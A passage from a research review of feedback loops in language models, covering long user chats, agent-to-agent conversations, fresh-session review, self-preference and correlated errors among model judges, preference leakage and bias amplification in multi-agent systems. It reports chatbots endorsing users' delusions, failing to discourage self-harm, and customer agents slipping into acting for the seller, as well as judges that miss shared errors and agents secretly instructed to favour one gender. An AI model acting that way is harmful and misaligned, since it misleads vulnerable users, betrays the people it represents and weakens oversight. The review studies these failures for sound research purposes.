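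Some newer or larger models did worse than older or smaller ones. GPT-4o had a higher rate than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a romantic or similar bond with the user in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not clearly change GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content.

An extra 100 messages of context raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already produced such content. Conversation length therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the chatbot's own earlier behavior. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of the real conversations were far longer than the excerpts, so the table may understate their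 rates.

### Agents that take on each other's roles

When two agents talk to each other, there may be no person to interrupt a loop by objecting or leaving. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different goals, mostly a customer and a seller. They counted cases of "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and speaks or acts like its partner. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to propose a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

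The scenarios were car sales, hotel booking and supply-chain purchasing. The researchers varied the customer's model most, because customer agents were more likely to echo than seller agents.

| Customer's model | Echoing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the scenario |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the scenario |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
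| GPT-4o | 17% in supply-chain purchasing, 25% in hotel booking, 58% in car sales |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the scenario |

The echoing rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by about 43 percentage points between scenarios. In a medical consultation, where the two agents were not bargaining, several models never echoed, although Llama 3.1 8B echoed 30% of the time. Overall, reasoning models echoed nearly as often as other models (32.8% compared with 37.7%).

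Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average (median 8), though it can start earlier. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, they usually started around turn 3 or 4. The average includes only conversations in which echoing occurred, and those lasted just 9.6 turns on average, so it could not have been much higher.

The researchers identified the first message in which an agent slipped out of its role, but did not test whether one slip led to more. The echoing rate therefore measures role confusion and is only indirect evidence of a loop. The agents reached a deal in 93% of conversations, and the researchers checked only those for echoing, so a company that tracked completed sales would not have noticed the problem. Requiring agents to state their role in every reply lowered the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. All of these models are now more than a year old.

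### Where long conversations between models end up

The plainest form of repetition appears in small, old models. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 2 13B reply to each other for 25 turns. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. In one, the text turned into a list of local shops and services that the speaker liked to visit. The 70% rate is a poor guide to current chatbots because both were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They also had no instructions, and each reply was limited to 50 tokens.

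Assistants can also settle into a characteristic style without repeating phrases. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A model debated either a copy of itself (self-play) or a different model (mixed play). They converted the replies to embeddings, adjusted for the topic and compared where the conversations ended.

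In self-play, each model's conversations tended to end in their own region of the embedding space. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like because a model's conversations on different topics approach the same region. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained combative.

For mixed play, they measured how much closer two models ended up than they had been in self-play:

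$C = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between end points in mixed play}}{\text{distance between end points in self-play}}$

$C$ averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs of models, equivalent to end points 10 units apart in self-play being 7.64 units apart in mixed play. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, whose end points were slightly further apart in mixed play than in self-play.

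The models influenced each other unequally. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner's self-play end point, while Claude Haiku moved 27%. These percentages are probably too high. The calculation uses a model's own self-play end point both as the start of its movement and as one end of the line towards its partner, so random variation in that point can look like movement towards the partner even if the partner has no effect.

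Ko and Geiping did not report what share of conversations entered a harmful loop. Their models settled into habits but did not consistently take more extreme positions. Ko and Geiping tested mostly small models, and used the larger Claude Opus 4.5 only in ten-turn self-play.

Anthropic reported that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages, a pattern it called "spiritual bliss". Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025, and no person took part in those conversations.

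*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models over much longer runs. In each run, three copies of one model talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic or task. The researchers did three runs with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it had started. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.192, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

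Thirteen kinds of intervention, such as different prompts, mixed groups of models and training for diversity, failed to restore a wider range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes word choice more random, expanded Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold but reduced its semantic diversity from 0.15 to 0.02. The range of ideas narrowed similarly when a single model read its own output, so the narrowing does not require a second model.

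Feedback may account for only a small part of this narrowness. On a measure of the breadth of ideas, the models' score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of a run, while Reddit discussions scored 0.313 higher than discussions between models on matched topics. The two comparisons used different conversations, but they suggest that the models' ideas were narrow in range from the start. A conversation without a purpose also does little to prompt them to explore further.

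### Knocking a loop off course

New text might move a loop out of a pattern it has settled into. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted text partway through. He grouped the results into clusters of similar text and checked whether each run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

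When the program added each output to the context, inserting about 40 tokens was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster. But two undisturbed runs with the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. The rate with insertions levelled off near 67%, so the largest effect beyond chance was about 32 percentage points. A single conversation may therefore drift somewhere strange by chance, and only repeated runs can show whether it tends to go there.

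The change lasted more often when the program kept more of the context. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, the rate was about 50%, rising to 75–80% for 1,500-token insertions. By the end of the run, the shorter context usually no longer contained the inserted text.

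In loops that keep only the latest output, replacing that output with inserted text nearly always changed the final cluster, but mainly because the replacement erased everything else. When the model saw the inserted text for one step and the program didn't save it, the final cluster changed only 12–32% of the time. Kaplanski's clusters group texts by similarity, not accuracy, so a run that returns to its original cluster may be returning to a wrong answer. His main experiments also used one small, older model.

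### The rates compared

| Study | Sample | Event counted | Rate | What the rate can be generalised to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof | 2,000 WildChat conversations with one user message | Repetition | 0.4% originally, 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single replies, not loops across turns |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Consumer use of Claude at that time |
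| Sharma and colleagues | Same | Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Same, as a lower bound |
| Sharma and colleagues | Same | Escalating distortion, moderate or severe | About 0.24–0.48%, if the 7,200 cases were complete | Same, as a rough estimate |
| Moore and colleagues, chat logs | 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported harm | User messages with delusional thinking | 15.5% | These 19 people |
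| Mehta and colleagues | Largely the same logs | Chatbot messages endorsing a delusion | 28.6% | These 19 people's chatbots |
| Moore and colleagues, DelusionEval | 589 excerpts chosen for harmful behaviour | GPT-5.4 replies with delusional content | 15.6% | GPT-5.4's replies to similar histories |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | More than 2,500 conversations between agents | Echoing | About 5–70%, depending on the model | Similar negotiations between older models |
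| Ko and Geiping | Seven mostly small models debating 20 topics | Movement of two models' end points towards each other | 23.6% of the distance, not of conversations | Debates between these models |
| Anthropic, as recounted by Ko and Geiping | Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 | "Spiritual bliss" pattern | More than 90% | That model talking to itself |
| Kong and colleagues | 15 runs of 1,000 rounds with five models | Distance in meaning from the start | 0.192 on average, not a share of runs | Closed groups of models without a task |
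| Maiti and colleagues | 50 conversations between two small base models | Repetition within 25 turns | 70% | Small base models without instructions |
| Kaplanski | 30-step loops with GPT-4o mini | Undisturbed pairs ending in different clusters | About 35% | Similar loops with that model |

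## Does reviewing in a fresh session help?

The easiest way to separate the scorer from the generator is a fresh-session review, in which the same model reads the finished work in a new conversation that leaves out the exchange that produced it. Models stick to their earlier answers less when they can't see them, but it is less clear that fresh reviewers find more mistakes. In the most direct test, they found about as many planted errors as ordinary self-reviewers did. Fresh reviewers also miss places where the work departs from something the user and the model agreed on only in the original conversation.

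### Three mistakes on one page

A new session removes several possible causes of bias. The reviewer has no first answer to give too much weight to and no earlier statements to stay consistent with. It also reads a much shorter text, which helps because models tend to use long contexts less reliably. But the reviewer has the same weights, so it also has the same gaps in knowledge and the same preferences in writing style.

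In an invented example, the owner of the lamp shop spends an afternoon writing a help page with a model. The finished page has three mistakes:

- Early on, the model assumes that all customers live in one country, and it promises next-day collection of damaged goods. The owner later adds a list of six countries the shop delivers to, but the model keeps the promise. A fresh reviewer can see that the two passages conflict.
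- The page gives customers 30 days to report damage. Nobody mentioned a limit, so the model filled in a common one. The fresh reviewer also believes that 30 days is normal and approves it.
- The owner said that the shop can't replace discontinued lamps, but the page leaves this out. The fresh reviewer never saw that message and has little reason to notice the gap.

The first kind of mistake is common. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models did more than a third worse on average when they received a task bit by bit instead of in one complete prompt. They often made assumptions in early turns and then relied on them too heavily.

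### Does a model defend an answer it can see?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this by hiding a model's first answer from it. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. It then saw each question again, sometimes with advice that the prompt attributed to another model, and gave a final answer. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

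Hiding the model's answer made it less stubborn, but also too easy to talk out of a right answer. When the advice contradicted a hidden answer, the model's confidence in that answer fell 0.30 below the level that Bayes' rule would justify. When the answer was visible, its confidence ended 0.09 above that level.

Results for scoring are clearer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, GPT-5 rated its own code patches. In a fresh context, a patch that passed its tests outscored one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated the patch one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. When a fresh reviewer was told who wrote the patch, its rating usually moved by less than half a point out of 10. The bias came mainly from where the patch appeared in the conversation, which a new session changes.

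But models still miss many mistakes in a fresh session. The large "blind spot" in *Self-Correction Bench* concerned errors that the researcher had planted. When models read their own uncorrected mistakes, presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even for planted errors, so they may gain less from a fresh session.

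### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh-session review with three alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one program counted Saturdays as working days, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

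The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors found, precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and F1 combines the two and is high only when both are.

| Review | What the reviewer could read | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 in each run |
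|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Fresh session with request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

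The second review in the same session is a control. If a fresh review helped only by giving the work another look, a second review in the same session should help as much, but the fresh review scored significantly higher (p = 0.004 after adjusting for multiple comparisons). However, the fresh review was not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or a fresh review that included the request (p = 0.057).

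So the experiment is better evidence against reviewing twice in one session than for starting a new one. The second reviewer could also read the first review, which may have led it to look for something new to report.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used only the first run and reported that fresh review beat all three alternatives. Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so he could not confirm that the findings were unedited model output. With that run included, all three differences would be significant. The remaining records also lack raw model output.

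Language also complicates the comparison, because the fresh reviewers wrote in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean, while the matching program used Korean keywords. The program may therefore have missed some of the fresh reviewers' correct findings, but reviewing in English may also have helped the model. The study covers only one model and one kind of material, and reviewers in every condition missed more than 70% of the errors.

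### Is it worth reviewing more than once?

In a follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of real errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03, but false alarms rose from 5.23 to 8.47, about eight for each extra real error found. This is probably because the reviewer was asked to find new errors when few easy ones were left.

Separate reviews may work better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two fresh reviews of the original 30 items together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, compared with an average of 27.1% for one. Someone still has to sort through the false alarms from both reviews.

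### When the reviewer needs the conversation

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured what a reviewer loses when it can't see the conversation. The name comes from a Google method in which a long-running session (the elephant) helps write a software design and fresh sessions (the goldfish) review it.

Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. For each document, another session wrote a conversation that could have led to the design. In one, the developer asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. A fresh session of Claude Opus then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

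| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found from the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is visibly wrong, contradictory or incomplete | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low by design because Farrag rejected any contradiction that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. The first row is more informative. After adjusting for judging errors, access to the conversation improved detection of missing decisions by 32.6 percentage points (98.33% interval 23.6 to 41.4).

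In the last row, reviewers who had read the conversation found visible defects about as often as those who had not, which counts against the idea that a conversation blinds its reader. In a smaller test on 15 documents, conversations about five times as long, at around 10,000 words, did no clear harm either. But these reviewers had not written the designs, and the prompt only presented the conversation as their own earlier exchange. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reading a conversation better than the effect of having taken part in one. Real sessions can also be much longer and may contain decisions that the user later reversed.

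Farrag also tested Google's full five-stage review without the conversation. It found 44.9% of the defects in about 9 minutes per document, compared with 50.4% in 1.8 minutes for a single fresh review.

A short record of decisions could give the reviewer the context it needs without the whole exchange. But if the model writes that record, it can copy its own mistaken assumptions into it. Another option is to keep the user's messages and drop the model's replies. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a finding that systems can sometimes do this in ordinary conversation without lowering the quality of the next reply. For the lamp shop's page, the reviewer would still see the owner's message about discontinued lamps. None of these studies tested dropping the replies for review.

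### Hiding the author in a debate

A system can also keep the earlier answers and hide who wrote them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tried this in debates in which copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. They looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed, and defined two rates:

$\text{Conformity} = P(\text{new answer} = \text{peer's old answer} \mid \text{they disagreed})$

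$\text{Obstinacy} = P(\text{new answer} = \text{own old answer} \mid \text{they disagreed})$

The gap is conformity minus obstinacy. In their model of debate, it has two sources:

$\Delta = \frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{S}$

Here $a$ is the agent's existing belief in each answer, $w$ is the weight it gives an answer because of who wrote it, and $S$ is the sum of its beliefs after the update. Between copies of one model, the differences in belief should cancel on average. Without labels, the weights should also be equal, so the gap should be close to zero.

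When labels showed which answer was its own, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, and the gap fell to 0.024. Qwen also became 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer after seeing a wrong one, but 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing a right one. Removing labels didn't always close the gap. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B's gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, so it favoured its own answers about as much as it had favoured its peer's.

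These results don't transfer easily to review. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the labels made agents defer too much to their peers, but in a self-scoring loop the concern is that the model defers too much to itself. A debater also sees a rival answer, so it can tell that something is in dispute. The lamp agent's reviewer would see only one answer, 30 days, and removing the author's name would give it no sign that the answer might be wrong.

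### Disguising the style

A judge may recognise its own writing even without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this by changing the wording. Their judges read a long passage and chose between their own answer to a question about it and another model's, each with a short explanation. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

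A separate model first replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. In cases where the judge had been wrong, this raised how often Mistral Small chose the right answer from 26.8% to 33.5%. Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air improved by about 3 points each. Human raters found no difference in quality, and the changes affected other judges much less, so the synonyms had not simply made the explanations worse.

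The gain is small, and the change can make judgments worse when the judge's own answer is right. Across cases where the judge's answer was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with changes ranging from +5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to −2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. The raw figures may also overstate how much bias there was to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for hard questions to this kind of comparison, Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by about 6 to 8 points, but two smaller judges showed no excess preference for theirs.

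Mahbub and Feng then disguised authorship more thoroughly by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have removed any advantage from familiar wording, but the judges favoured their own wrong answers more than before. With no difference in style, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

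## Does using a different model as the judge help?

Using a second model as the judge removes self-preference in the strict sense, because the judge didn't write the answer. It doesn't remove mistakes that both models make. A model from another company, trained on much the same web text, will probably judge the lamp agent's 30 days equally plausible. A different model usually catches more wrong answers than the model that wrote them. But models from different developers share mistakes far more often than chance would predict, so extra judges help less than their number suggests.

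### What shared mistakes do to a panel

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of wrong answers, and a program saves an answer only if all three pass it. If their misses are independent, a wrong answer gets through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same answers, it gets through 20% of the time, and the second and third judges use more compute without catching any more wrong answers.

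Even a partial overlap in judges' blind spots can greatly increase the share of wrong answers that a panel passes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of wrong answers, and half of those misses come from a blind spot that all three share. The panel then passes every wrong answer in the blind spot, which is 10% of all wrong answers, and independent misses add another 0.1%. That is about 13 times the rate for three independent judges, and adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 10%.

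Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ gives the number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth:

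$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. As the number of judges $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better of two replies, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But finding the best judge requires items with known correct answers, so a panel can still protect an operator from picking a bad one.

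Many of these items were ambiguous, which might make any group of judges look correlated. But Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of items. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models provided only 2.7. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their number of independent votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

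### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Choosing judges from different families barely helped in that experiment. Their errors correlated at about 0.44 on average within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same tendency among older models. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

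Having the same developer raised the agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may be an artefact, because if a benchmark's official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer as a judge that marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it shared some of their wrong answers and marked those correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was incorrect.

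Recent models still share errors when used as judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

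Many of these judgments were ratings on a scale, and Jev and all three language models mostly gave lower ratings than people did. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore reflect a difference in what counts as a 3. A second judge fixed few of these errors, whatever their cause. When a system sent only the decision model's uncertain cases to one of the three language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The gain was this small even though the researchers used the correct answers to decide which cases counted as uncertain.

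### Does a judge favour its own family?

A judge can also favour models related to it. As with self-preference, researchers have to separate favouritism from quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this by comparing the scores that different judges gave the same model family. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge rated its own text. In paired comparisons, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. All four families scored higher with their own judge than with the others, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma).

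The simpler method of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's text as to other text. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference. The true preference may be larger than 3 to 8 points, because Awuni and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie when the judge changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. This happened in 55.4% of comparisons, and any preference in them is hidden.

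Other tests found a smaller or less consistent bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges did not consistently favour their own families. On one measure, the GPT judge scored GPT's descriptions lower than the Gemini judge did.

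A shared brand name is also only a rough guide to how similar two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it. Excluding the judge's own model from a comparison therefore doesn't make the judge neutral.

### Preference leakage

Two models can be related through training data even if they have different names and makers. Suppose the lamp shop fine-tunes a small open model on replies written by GPT-4o, then uses GPT-4o as an outside judge. The small model has learned GPT-4o's habits, and the judge may reward them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

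They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers. Two students then competed, with each student's teacher acting as a judge. If $w_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$, and $m_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, the leakage score is

$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-m_i}{m_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-m_j}{m_j}\right)$

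If each judge gives its own student a 62% win rate and the rival judge gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. Mistral 7B students trained by GPT-4o and Gemini had almost this score. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
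| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. The judges in the last two rows were different models, so some of the drop may come from how those judges score in general. The table also covers only one pair of teachers, and for another pair, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero.

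Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it recognises the author would not reveal the problem. A small classifier, however, identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students had picked up a recognisable style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, instead of training on them, gave a slightly negative leakage score (−2.7%).

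Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. Leakage is therefore more likely to make saved replies converge on one style than to make the judge approve a reply that misstates the return policy.

### A panel from different companies

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that ranks models for a task without human labels. A pool of models writes test questions, answers them and scores the answers. To prevent judges from favoring models from their own family, the system can exclude any judge made by the same company as the model under test.

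To see how much bias this would remove, the researchers used GPT-4o mini as both a contestant and a judge in three subject areas. They measured how much more it favoured itself over a rival than judges from Anthropic and Google favoured it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was +0.04 for clinical reasoning and −0.04 for both law and drug interactions. Excluding judges from the same company changed no model's score by more than 0.016 and left every ranking the same. The remaining bias was therefore negligible, but the test involved one small, older model and 40 questions per subject.

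The exclusion rule does not address mistakes that different models share. On science questions with known answers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical verdicts on every item. Apartsin and Aperstein interpret this as independent judges converging on the truth, and the verdicts were mostly correct. But all three judges shared any mistake that one of them made, so using judges from three companies caught no more errors on this test than using one.

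CoEval can also give less weight to judges that disagree with the rest. This worked well against judges that scored at random, even when six of them joined four competent ones. But when five judges shared the same systematic error, they outvoted the four good judges and reversed the ranking. CoEval relies on using judges from different companies to prevent such a majority. That is risky, because the strongest correlations in Kohli's results were between models from different companies.

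### Does dividing the work among more agents help?

Some systems spread a decision over several agents that read each other's work. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether this reduces bias. Their benchmark, Discrim-Eval-Open, has 70 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant. Each scenario has three candidates who differ in age, gender and race. An agent assigns the candidates probabilities that sum to 1 and gives its reasons, which later agents read before assigning their own probabilities.

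The researchers treated an equal split as unbiased and measured departures from it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With the $k$ probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(2l-k-1)\,p_{(l)}$

With three candidates, the score is two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. A split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.267, and a split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The researchers then divided each later score by the first agent's average, so a result of 2 means the gap has doubled.

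In a chain of four identical agents, the gap grew along the chain for all eight models tested. Giving the agents professions (doctor, lawyer, engineer and merchant) or functions (judge, analyst, reflector and summariser) did not stop the growth. The reflector, which re-examined the earlier reasoning, sometimes narrowed the gap, but the gap widened again by the last agent. The gap also grew in three layouts that differ in which agents read which others (spindle, parallel and fully connected), often most in the fully connected one.

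They also mixed two models in a fully connected system and ran it for four iterations:

| Models in the system | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini only | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 only | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

Adding DeepSeek-R1 to a GPT-4o mini system helped, but using DeepSeek-R1 alone helped more. The results showed no sign that the two models corrected each other.

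This measure records how lopsided a choice is, whether or not the reasons for it are good. Agents that become more confident after a discussion will score as more biased even if they show no consistent prejudice. Some consistent preferences did appear, though. A chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents ended up favouring younger people, women and Black people.

### When agents amplify a bias and when they suppress it

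Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a known bias and followed it through a system. The task was to predict from school records whether students would pass a course. The researchers secretly instructed some agents to favour female or male students in borderline cases. They measured the effect as

$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$

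where $b$ is a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction, $r$ is the rate with it, $f$ is the favoured group and $o$ is the other group. If the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 20% and the other group's rises from 30% to 35%, the result is 0.15.

In one design, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made the prediction. A larger design added a conventional statistical predictor that was not a language model. The system used the predictor's probability if the predictor and the prediction agent agreed, and otherwise a third agent decided. The table gives the results for mathematics students when the instruction favoured women.

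| Model | Prediction agent biased, no statistical predictor | Prediction agent biased, with predictor | Each of the three agents biased in turn, effects added up, with predictor | All three agents biased at once, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
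| Qwen3.6+ | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

With one biased agent, the larger design reduced the average effect by 74%. With every agent biased, it reduced the effect by only about 30% compared with the smaller design. The statistical predictor never received the instruction, so it could block a biased prediction. But when it disagreed with the prediction agent, an agent with the same bias made the decision. As in the three-judge example, the agents shared a flaw, though here it was a planted bias rather than a natural blind spot.

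Wu and colleagues conclude that agents working together amplify bias beyond the sum of their individual biases. In the larger design, this was true only of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, and only slightly for GPT-5.4. For the other three models, the combined effect was less than the sum. The experiment shows that a shared bias can persist when agents divide the work, but it doesn't establish that the combined effect generally exceeds the sum.

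### Three kinds of role separation

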